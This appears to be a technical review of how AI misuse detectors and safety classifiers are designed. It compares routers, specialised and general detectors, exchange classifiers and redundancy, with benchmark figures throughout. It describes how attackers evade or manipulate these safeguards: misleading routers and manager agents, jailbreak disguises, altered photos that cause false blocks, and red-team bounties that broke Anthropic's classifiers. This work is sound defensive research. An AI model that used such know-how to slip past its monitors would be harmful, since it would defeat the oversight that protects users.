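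The same paper describes a slower problem, in which a router's past decisions become its future training data. In a safety system, no specialised detector checks messages on the null route, so the operator gets little evidence of mistakes there. An attacker who could influence enough of this data might make the router worse each time the operator retrained it. RouteGuard avoids the problem as long as its training labels come from outside the system. An operator who wants to learn from live traffic could send a random sample of null-routed messages to the detectors.

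Routers may also lose much of their value when requests differ from their training data, as new attacks usually do. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested routers that send each request to whichever model seems likely to respond most safely. They held whole categories of harmful request out of training. Compared with always using the model that had looked safest on the training data, routing reduced the rate of harmful responses by only 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on how many models the router could choose from. In 82% to 91% of the groups of models they tried, the router sent every request to that same model.

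A router can also decide too early. In AgentDojo, the malicious instruction reaches an agent partway through its task, after the router has chosen a model. Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that even a perfect router would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points. The models already did little harm on this benchmark, so there was little to reduce, but the timing problem applies more widely. If a conversation starts harmlessly and the router selects the null route, the operator has to run the router again as new text arrives, or later harm will go unchecked.

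### Running every detector

The simplest way to remove the openings a router gives attackers is to remove the router and send every message to every detector. Whether this takes more computation depends on the sizes of the router and the detectors. RouteGuard's five detectors have 3 billion parameters in total, while its two best routers have 4 billion and 8 billion, so running all five detectors on every message could take less computation than running either router. The system would probably raise more false alarms, because the router keeps most harmless messages away from the detectors. Mo and colleagues don't report results for this version, so it isn't clear how many more.

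When the detectors need a lot of compute, the operator can compromise between running all of them and relying entirely on the first stage. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a lightweight classifier estimates the probability that a message is harmful. If this probability is within a set margin of the threshold, the message goes to a stage that uses more compute. With a threshold of 0.15 and a margin of 0.05, the pipeline passes on messages that score between 0.10 and 0.20. Widening the margin to 0.15 extends this range to between 0 and 0.30, which reduces misses but uses more compute.

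This works best when the messages the classifier gets wrong score near the threshold. An attacker can defeat it by making the classifier confident enough that a harmful message is harmless to put its score below the margin. In the example with the wider margin, no score is low enough for this, because the margin extends to zero. But a margin that wide gives up most of the savings, since harmless messages usually have low scores too.

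### When one agent briefs the others

In a system of agents, the manager can do more damage than a router because it also shapes how the other agents interpret the message. In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, the manager writes notes to the expert agents (a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist) based on the content and a profile of what the user finds offensive. In one example, its note describes the user as highly sensitive to attacks on identity and directs the sociologist agent to focus on dehumanising comparisons. If the experts' analyses conflict, the manager can call another agent that imitates the user's judgement. A final agent then uses all the analyses to decide whether the content is hateful.

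If someone phrases a threat as a joke, the manager might mistake it for crude humour and ask only the linguist whether the language is insulting. The linguist could answer correctly and still miss the threat. With only one expert, there would be no disagreement to prompt the manager to call the tie-breaker, and the final agent would receive a single analysis based on the manager's mistake. Consulting all three experts might not help if the manager gave each the same misleading note.

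The paper reports better accuracy from this design but doesn't test the system against an attacker. On 1,702 test items from 100 user profiles, the system's macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and neutral comments) was 81.5%, compared with 74.5% for a single agent with the same user profiles. The full system caught 750 of 752 hateful comments but also flagged 311 of 950 neutral ones, a false-alarm rate of about 33%. The single agent had no experts, no notes from a manager and no final synthesis, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the notes.

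Designers can reduce the manager's influence by giving each expert the raw content and having it reach a verdict before it receives any other component's interpretation. With only three experts, running all of them every time would take at most three times as many expert calls as running one. The experts would still need a description of what the user finds offensive, which the system could copy directly from the stored profile. The manager could then request a second reading, provided that this reading can add a reason to block but can't erase the first verdict.

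Separate readings can still produce the same mistakes. All the agents in the paper's experiments run on GPT-4.1-mini, so wording that misleads the manager may also mislead the experts. The final agent is another possible target, because it reads analyses that might repeat the attacker's words. Replacing it with a fixed rule, such as blocking whenever any expert reports harm, would remove that target.

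### Gaps between harm types

Developers also have to decide which harms each detector covers. Consider a message that demands money and threatens to publish the recipient's intimate photos. In RouteGuard, it could belong to the social-risks detector, which covers harassment and sexual content, or to the detector for non-violent misconduct. If the training examples don't make clear where blackmail belongs, both detectors might output "none". A general detector can block the message even if it can't determine which label fits, since every plausible label is harmful.

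Unclear boundaries are common. When three language models labelled GuardZoo, they disagreed about the verdict or the exact categories on 38% of the samples. RouteGuard reduces the problem by allowing several labels per message, so one labelled as both harassment and misconduct trains both detectors to respond. Designers could also make the domains overlap, or add a general detector to catch what falls between them, but either change would probably increase false alarms.

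Detectors can also perform poorly on harms clearly within their scope. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used more than 150 policy documents to create over 100,000 test examples in eight areas, including finance, law and social media. They wrote a harmless example on a similar topic for each harmful one, and tested 19 detectors. On categories based on Instagram's policies, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

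These were general detectors, so splitting didn't cause the unevenness. Supporters of splitting could even use some of the results, since separate detectors are meant to avoid trade-offs between categories. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, the average F1 on the Instagram categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and the score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

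Kang and colleagues also attacked the five most advanced detectors, using harmful examples that all five had caught before the attack. The table shows the share each detector missed afterwards. "LLM Guard" is GPT-4o instructed to act as a detector.

| Detector | Average missed under attack | Lowest area | Highest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% | 3.6% (finance) | 35.6% (EU data protection) |
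| LLM Guard | 64.5% | 33.2% (finance) | 99.1% (EU data protection) |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% | 42.0% (finance) | 89.2% (education) |
| MDJudge 2 | 77.6% | 52.9% (law) | 97.0% (code) |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% | 67.4% (EU AI Act) | 99.7% (education) |

In examples based on the EU AI Act, the detectors also held up better on severe harms that the law prohibits, such as subliminal manipulation, than on less strictly regulated ones, such as bias in insurance. WildGuard missed almost none of the prohibited practices. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because severe harms have clearer meanings and developers train detectors less thoroughly on less severe ones.

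Uneven strength is especially useful to an attacker who can influence the router. Some attacks in this benchmark are designed to make a detector misidentify the harm category. A general detector that picks the wrong category can still block the message, but a router that makes the same mistake may send the message to a detector that has learned to ignore the harm the message actually contains.

Under attack, WildGuard missed the smallest share in every area. Defenders of splitting might see the detectors' uneven strength as a reason to choose the best one for each area, but with these five that would mean using WildGuard for all of them. None of the five was built for a single area, though, so the test doesn't measure how well a purpose-built detector would have done.

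### Getting harmless content blocked

Attackers may also want a detector to block harmless content, for instance to disrupt a competitor's service. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this threat in four detectors that check images together with text. With full access to a detector, they made it flag harmless photos as unsafe by altering the photos in ways people would barely notice. A user who unknowingly included one of these photos in an ordinary request could then be refused.

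The altered photos caused false alarms in 75.6% to 85.9% of tests, depending on the detector, even though the researchers hadn't tailored them to the accompanying requests. In a separate test on two of the detectors, the researchers triggered a specific category of false alarm, such as violent crime or sexual content, 77% to 81% of the time. A service that suspends accounts over certain categories could therefore suspend innocent users. Simple image processing, such as compression or blurring, helped only a little, reducing the success rate from 78% to between 61% and 71% in a test with smaller alterations.

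The photos rarely worked on detectors other than the one the researchers targeted. Their success rate on the other three was between 0.7% and 3.7%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to differences in how the detectors process images. Whether this protects a split system depends on the aggregator. If any detector can block a message alone, the attacker can target the most vulnerable one, and a successful attack blocks the message even if the others classify the photo correctly. Each added detector gives the attacker another possible target and adds its own ordinary false alarms.

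Requiring two detectors to agree would stop most of these photos, but specialised detectors usually can't confirm each other's verdicts. If the violence detector flags a photo, the self-harm detector's "none" is no evidence of a mistake, because that detector doesn't check for violence. The operator would need a second violence detector, preferably one that processes images differently. A router offers some protection, since an altered photo can't trigger a false alarm unless the router sends it to a detector. However, the router also gives attackers another way to get harmful content through.

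### Are the new parts weaker?

Attackers have defeated safeguards with several stages, including the pair of input and output detectors that Cunningham and colleagues later replaced. Defenders of splitting the decision reply that attackers defeat single detectors too, and that a larger attack surface matters only if the new parts are weaker than what they replace.

The series formula shows how reliable a router has to be. Suppose that, under attack, a general detector misses 20% of harmful messages, while a specialised detector misses only 8% of those that reach it. The split system does better if (1 − mᵣ) × 0.92 is greater than 0.80, so the router must misdirect fewer than about 13% of harmful messages. RouteGuard's router might not meet that standard, because it makes much the same judgement as the general detector that misses 20%. But a router can have a higher false-alarm rate than a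 general detector, because referring a harmless message uses some computation and leaves the final decision to a specialised detector. Designers can therefore restrict the null route to messages that the router classifies as harmless with very high confidence.

The defenders' reply is strongest for systems without a router. If every detector reads every message and any of them can block it, adding a detector can't let through a message the system would otherwise have blocked. Even if the new detector is easy to fool, an attacker who fools it still has to get past the others. But the new detector can raise the false-alarm rate, and operators who respond by loosening the other detectors' thresholds could give attackers an opening.

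## The case for one detector that sees the whole exchange

Dividing the work among several detectors often means dividing the text too, and a detector that receives only part of a conversation may miss harm that is clear only from the whole. Supporters of a single detector argue that it avoids this loss of context. Some also argue that recognising harm depends mostly on a general understanding of language, so specialised training adds little.

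### How two detectors can miss the same harm

Anthropic's earlier input and output classifiers, which Cunningham and colleagues replaced, lost context in this way. Both looked for misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the input classifier did not receive the response and the output classifier did not receive the prompt.

An output classifier that sees only the reply can't tell whether "The house is usually empty after six" is harmful. The sentence is harmless if someone asked when to deliver a parcel, but not if they asked when to break in. An input classifier can miss a request scattered in pieces, because the request may become recognisable only when the model assembles them in its response, after the input classifier has run.

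Disguising an exchange like this also makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive a poor answer. But the gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

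Their solution, the exchange classifier, checks the prompt alone, then each new batch of the response together with everything before it. The system stores its computation for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to start again with every batch. For the exchange classifier, the researchers reused the input classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to recognise CBRN misuse, and gave it the response as well as the prompt, without training it specially for this job.

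### What red-teamers found

The researchers offered bounties of up to $35,000 to people who could break the safeguards. Participants had to find a single method that made the protected model answer eight questions about CBRN weapons. Language models graded the answers against those of a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers to more than five questions each scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's.

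| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system (probe and exchange classifier) | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

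Red-teamers found vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at less than half the rate they did in the earlier pair of classifiers. Four attacks on the pair got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail, and their creators reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours.

These numbers are small, however. If the two systems had been equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The evidence is stronger for all three systems that read the whole exchange, which together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A result that favourable would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This calculation treats the tests as equivalent, although the later ones used newer classifiers, some different questions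 and different rewards.

Context may not explain the whole improvement. The earlier pair used a smaller model to check responses, while the exchange classifier used Haiku for everything, so some of the gain could have come from the more capable model. Testing Haiku on responses without their prompts would separate the two explanations. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the pair and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

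These results don't show that the newer systems are unbreakable. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most questions in an area) for the two-stage system, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Refusals and computing cost

Reading the whole exchange took 50% more compute than running the earlier pair, because a larger model had to process every response. The two-stage version reduced the compute needed by screening traffic with a smaller exchange classifier first. In the final system, a linear probe does the screening. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores.

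The final system costs 3.5% as much to run as the earlier pair. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the cost of running the protected model. Part of the saving came from newer models and better engineering, not from the design itself. Updating the larger classifier reduced its cost by a factor of three before the researchers added a cheaper first stage.

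In a month of testing on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. That rate is slightly higher than for the exchange classifier alone, but lower than for the earlier pair. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals is at most about 0.05%.

### Splitting the harms without splitting the text

Anthropic's earlier pair split the decision by stage, not by harm type. All four systems in the comparison screened only for CBRN misuse, so the exchange classifier is also a specialised detector by the definitions used here. The results support giving a detector the whole exchange, but they don't show that the same detector should also cover hate speech or self-harm.

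Defenders of specialised detectors can accept that a detector should see the whole exchange and still keep their design, because a self-harm detector and a cyberattack detector can each read the full conversation. That requirement is an objection to a split system only when one component receives less, such as an expert agent that gets a manager's summary or a router that reads only the opening message.

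Access to the text isn't quite enough, though, because each detector also has to learn which parts matter. Suppose a user says they are tired of everything and later asks how many sleeping pills come in a packet. A self-harm detector may receive both messages but fail to connect them if it was trained to leave all mentions of drugs to another detector. Developers would need to train it on examples in which a fact about one subject changes the meaning of a remark about another. A general detector needs such examples too, but it hasn't been trained to ignore drugs.

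Running five specialised Haiku-sized classifiers that each read the whole exchange would also take about five times the computation of running one. Linear probes could need much less, because the protected model has already processed the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. A developer could train one probe per harm and give all of them the full context with almost no extra computation. The paper tests probes only on CBRN misuse, so it isn't clear how well they would recognise harms that depend more on tone or social context.

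### The BELLS benchmark

The argument from general capability rests largely on BELLS, a benchmark from the French research centre CeSIA. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares detectors sold or released for safety with ordinary language models. Its title refers to the idea that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

BELLS varies prompts by how harmful the request is (harmless, borderline or harmful) and by whether the user asks directly or uses a jailbreak. It has 330 direct prompts at each level of harm, and the harmful ones cover 11 categories. The researchers turned these prompts into more than 5,000 jailbreak attempts by altering characters in the text, using fictional stories and having a language model rewrite the prompts.

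They gave six general models a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The overall score is

BELLS score = ¼ × (direct harm caught) + ¼ × (jailbreaks caught) + ½ × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A detector that blocks nothing scores 0.5, and so does one that blocks everything.

| System | Type | Direct harm caught | Jailbreaks caught | False-alarm rate | BELLS score |
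|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General model | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | General model | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General model | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | General model | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | General model | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
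| NeMo (Nvidia) | Safety system | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Safety system | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard (Protect AI) | Safety system | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | Safety system | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | Safety system | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The paper's own summary table has the headings of the two detection columns the other way round. That must be a mistake, because its results for individual harms show LLM Guard catching almost no direct requests. (This LLM Guard is a product, not the GPT-4o detector of the same name in *POLY-GUARD*.)

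All six general models ranked above all five safety systems. But the gap between Mistral Large and NeMo is well within the margin of error, and NeMo runs on a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. The weakest systems seem to have learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak but not harmful content. According to the team's blog post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, such systems flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe when it was placed in a jailbreak template.

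That is a serious weakness in a detector working alone. But developers built Prompt Guard and LLM Guard to catch attacks, and an operator could pair either with a detector that recognises harmful content. Mariaccia and colleagues tested each product by itself, reasoning that a real misuse filter has to handle many kinds of threat. Their results therefore don't show how well a combination would work.

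Llama Guard 4 is a fairer comparison because Meta built it to recognise harmful content. The researchers tested it only on direct requests, where it caught an average of about 63% across the 11 categories. The six general models averaged between 75% and 87%, and all of them caught every direct CBRN request, while Llama Guard 4 caught 70%. But Llama Guard 4 caught 47% of harmful requests for expert advice, more than any general model. GPT-4 caught 30% and DeepSeek V3 only 3%. Perhaps those requests broke rules that a model can't infer from the word "harmful". The comparison might slightly favour GPT-4, since the researchers used it for the initial labelling of the prompts.

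BELLS provides little evidence about splitting by harm type. Llama Guard 4 is a general detector in the sense used here. GPT-4 outperformed it, which shows the value of a more capable model, but a developer could also build several specialised detectors on a capable model.

### Newer detectors narrow the gap

By 2026, dedicated detectors (again meaning those built for safety, not for one harm) had caught up with general models on harmful prompts without a jailbreak. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems on a successor to the benchmark. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of these prompts with no false alarms, while the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. The difference in detection wasn't statistically significant. The dedicated detectors were typically about five times faster.

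General models still did better on jailbreaks, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. The original BELLS score left out harmless requests written as jailbreaks, so it didn't penalise a detector for flagging them all. The newer benchmark includes them. The median false-alarm rate on these requests was 50.4% for dedicated jailbreak detectors and 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests.

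The result reversed again for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. PIGuard, a detector built for this problem, caught 92.1% of injections with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. Waibl and colleagues had asked the general models to look for harm, not planted instructions, so the models may have missed injections that a better prompt would have helped them catch.

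In jailbreak tests of models from the same family, the newer or larger model usually raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, had a false-alarm rate of 14.4%, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but it detected only slightly more attacks (77.7%, compared with 76.6%). An operator who chose the newer model would block fewer innocent users, but attackers would have nearly as good a chance of getting through. Neither version of the benchmark tests conversations of several turns, so neither can measure the advantage of reading a whole exchange.

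### One model, many questions

A single detector can still treat harms separately. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, present a 3-billion-parameter model that answers one yes-or-no question at a time about a text, an image or both. It computes its score the same way ShieldGemma does. The operator can write any question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and can cover another harm by adding a question, but the same weights answer all of them.

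Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral on about 54 million examples. They converted many public datasets with different labels into the same question format, so they did not need to agree on one list of harms. They also paired the same harmful text with different questions. A message urging arson should produce "yes" to a question about violence and "no" to one about an unrelated harm. RouteGuard's detectors learn a similar distinction when they output "none" for harms outside their domains, but Shieldstral learns it within one model.

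Shieldstral had an average F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks, level with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters. On benchmarks with images it reached 83.8%, compared with 77.6% for the next-best detector. Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3% on a new list of harms with different names and boundaries from those in training, behind GPT-OSS-Safeguard's 94.1%. Many of the wrong answers in this test were plausible, such as calling a description of kidnapping physical violence. The larger model writes out its reasoning before answering, which takes more time and computation.

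These results weaken the claim that different harms need different weights, though there was some sign of interference. Adding examples with fine distinctions between harms raised F1 on a validation set of such cases from 61.1% to 84.4%, but lowered it on a standard benchmark from 88.5% to 87.1%. The researchers reduced this conflict without keeping separate detectors. They blended the weights of the versions trained with and without those examples, plus a small share of a general-purpose model, and the blended model scored 88.7% on the fine distinctions and 88.0% on the standard benchmark.

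Like a set of specialised detectors, Shieldstral can miss a harm such as blackmail if the operator asks only about other specific harms. The model's training included broad questions such as "Is this content harmful?", so an operator can use one to catch what the specific questions miss. However, the question comes before the content in the prompt, so the model has to process the content again for each question. Asking about RouteGuard's 15 categories one by one would mean running Shieldstral 15 times, which takes far more computation than running all five of RouteGuard's detectors once.

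Reading text and images together doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise harm in the combination. In some of Shieldstral's training data, an image with text was labelled unsafe if either part was unsafe. Under that rule, a photo of a bridge with the caption "this would solve your problems" could count as safe, since neither part is harmful alone. A detector trained only on such labels would see both parts but wouldn't be taught to recognise harm that arises only from their combination. Shieldstral's benchmarks are also fixed sets of examples, so its scores don't measure resistance to an adaptive attacker.

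### A single point of failure

Relying on one detector is risky because a disguise that gets past it may work for every harm it covers, including fraud, malware and weapons. Waibl and colleagues found such a weakness in general models, which caught a median of only 10.1% of prompts that used pictures made from keyboard characters. Dedicated jailbreak detectors did better, at 43.1%, but the two that caught these prompts reliably also flagged most of the harmless ones.

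Even a detector with good judgement can fail because of bugs in the surrounding software. Cunningham and colleagues report that such bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks during development and red-teaming. If a bug stops the only detector from receiving part of a conversation, nothing else will check that part. Separate detectors could limit the damage, but only if they don't all depend on the same faulty software.

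Anthropic's final system combines a probe with a classifier, so it isn't strictly a single detector. The probe is also a coordination point, because it can prevent a harmful exchange from reaching the classifier. Yet this system had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four. A gate between two detectors doesn't have to make a system weak, at least when the gate reads the whole exchange and keeps checking as the response develops.

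The CeSIA team also saw some benefit in using more than one model. In a small test described in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Gemini 2.5 voted on whether each of 100 prompts was harmful. The vote caught 94% of the harmful prompts, compared with 90% for the best single model, a difference that could come down to two or three prompts. All three models answered the same broad question, so any gain came from differences between the models and not from giving each a different harm to look for.

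## When several detectors amount to redundancy

The three models in the CeSIA team's vote could compensate for one another's errors, but specialised detectors usually can't. If only the violence detector covers violence, and it misses 10% of violent messages, the whole system misses 10% of them, however many other detectors it runs. The self-harm detector doesn't catch the missed threats because it correctly classifies them as containing no self-harm.

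Dividing harms among detectors can produce a much higher miss rate than having every detector check for every harm. Suppose five detectors each miss 10% of the harmful messages they cover. If each covers a different harm, the system misses 10% of harmful messages. If all five cover every harm, err independently and can each block a message alone, a harmful message gets through only when all five miss it, which happens with 0.1⁵ of harmful messages, or 1 in 100,000.

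A divided system gets some redundancy when a message involves several harms, as in GuardZoo's smart-lock conversation. But most of GuardZoo's unsafe examples have only one label, and an attacker can often leave out the second harm.

An operator who wants a second check on every harm could run a general detector alongside the specialised ones. How much this helps depends on how often the general detector misses the same messages as the specialised ones.

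### How often two detectors miss the same message

Let M₁ be 1 when the first detector misses a harmful message and 0 when it catches it, and define M₂ the same way for the second detector. The averages of M₁ and M₂ are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. Both detectors miss a message exactly when M₁M₂ = 1, so the joint miss rate is the average of M₁M₂.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This gives

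P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this formula to question the common advice to stack several safeguards around a language model. People who give this advice usually assume that ρ is about zero, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found no earlier work that had measured it for any pair of safeguards.

For detectors with miss rates of 10% and 20%, the formula becomes 0.02 + 0.12ρ.

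| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first detector's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 2% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 0% |

The correlation can't go above about 0.67 here, because the two detectors can't both miss more messages than the better one misses on its own. At that maximum, the weaker detector catches nothing that the better one misses. The maximum depends on the miss rates, so correlations from different pairs aren't directly comparable. With miss rates of 1% and 20%, the maximum is only 0.20, and even a correlation that low would mean that the weaker detector adds no protection.

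### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily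 tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened 127 times if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people get them wrong in the same way. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it is useless.

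*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Twenty-three models each wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and more than half of the possible pairs among them failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these programs calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

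Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of the reduction came from outvoting one program that caused over half of all the individual failures. Voting couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

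Harm detectors that share training data or a base model may fail on the same inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with shared characteristics make more of the same mistakes. It also found that errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models, so two excellent detectors may still make the same errors.

### Choosing detectors with different weaknesses

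Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply this line of research to attackers. They point out that extra copies protect against only some threats. A second server helps if a fire destroys the first. If each server has its own password, an attacker has to guess both, but if the two share a security hole, breaking into the second takes almost no extra effort. Similarly, a message that gets past one detector will normally get past a second copy of it, because both will give the message the same score.

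Their main example is a pair of intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer network for break-ins. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that detector A misses attack x, and P(x) the probability that x is the next attack. Suppose that the two detectors err independently on any particular attack. Over all attacks, the joint miss rate is then

P(both miss) = Σ P(x)θ_A(x)θ_B(x) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B),

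where Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive when the attacks that are hard for A are also hard for B.

For example, suppose that half of all harmful messages are plain and half are disguised. Two detectors catch every plain message, and each misses 40% of the disguised ones, so each misses 20% of harmful messages overall. If their misses were independent across all harmful messages, both would miss 4% of them. But if their misses are independent only among the disguised messages, both miss 40% × 40% = 16% of those, which is 8% of all harmful messages. The rate is higher only because the same messages are difficult for both detectors.

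If the second detector instead catches every disguised message and misses 40% of the plain ones, its average miss rate is still 20%, but the joint miss rate is zero.

Some security specialists object to this use of probability because attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender still doesn't know which attack will come next. That's true, but attackers can change how often each kind of attack occurs. If they send only disguised messages, the first pair's joint miss rate doubles from 8% to 16%, while the second pair's stays at zero.

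Littlewood and Strigini describe three ways to make components fail differently:

- **Separation** keeps the components away from common causes of failure. For detectors, this could mean different teams and training data.
- **Forced diversity** makes the developers use different methods, such as a text classifier and a linear probe.
- **Tailored diversity** chooses each component for its strength against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

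An operator who paired a detector that recognises the form of a jailbreak with one that recognises harmful content would be using tailored diversity.

The two best detectors aren't necessarily the best pair. Say detector A misses 10% of harmful messages, B misses 12% and C misses 25%. If the correlation between A's misses and B's is 0.8, together they miss 9%, hardly better than A alone. If A and C are independent, they miss only 2.5%.

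To choose well, the operator needs miss rates for each type of attack. Suppose that A misses 2% of plain messages and 30% of disguised ones, while B misses 15% and 5%. The pair can't miss more of either type than its better member does, so it misses at most 2% of plain messages and 5% of disguised ones. With equal numbers of each, the pair misses at most 3.5% overall, compared with 16% for A alone and 10% for B alone. These limits hold however correlated the detectors' misses are, but they assume that new attacks resemble the ones in the test.

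Breaking results down by harm type also avoids mistaking specialisation for redundancy. Suppose that 60% of harmful messages are violent and the other 40% involve self-harm. The violence detector misses 10% of the violent messages and all of the self-harm messages, while the self-harm detector misses 20% of the self-harm messages and all of the violent ones. Across all harmful messages, their miss rates are 46% and 68%, and both detectors miss 14%. The correlation between their misses is about −0.74, the lowest possible with those miss rates, so the pair appears as diverse as possible. But neither detector provides a backup for the other, because only one of them can detect each type of harm.

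### The price of letting any detector block

When any detector can block a message alone, false alarms accumulate. If n detectors each have a false-alarm rate f and their false alarms are independent, a harmless message gets past all of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The system's false-alarm rate is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 1%, five detectors block 4.9% of harmless messages and 15 detectors block 14%.

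False alarms are unlikely to be fully independent. The combined false-alarm rate is at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of all the rates, so for 15 detectors at 1% it lies between 1% and 15%. Correlation lowers the combined rate, since two detectors that wrongly flag the same message block only one message. False alarms probably overlap less between detectors for different harms than between detectors for the same harm, because different harmless content sets them off. A war film might trigger the violence detector, while a question about medication might trigger the self-harm detector.

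To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1% with 15 independent detectors, the operator would have to limit each to about 0.067%, or one harmless message in 1,500. With stricter thresholds, the detectors would miss more harmful messages. How many more depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores for harmless and harmful messages follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector that misses 10% of harmful messages at a false-alarm rate of 1% would miss about 34% at 0.067%.

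If each of the 15 detectors is the only one for its harm, the operator has to deal with 15 sets of false alarms without getting a second check on any harm. A specialised detector has to be considerably more accurate than a general one to make up for that. But a general detector with a separate threshold for each of 15 labels has much the same problem if any label can trigger a block.

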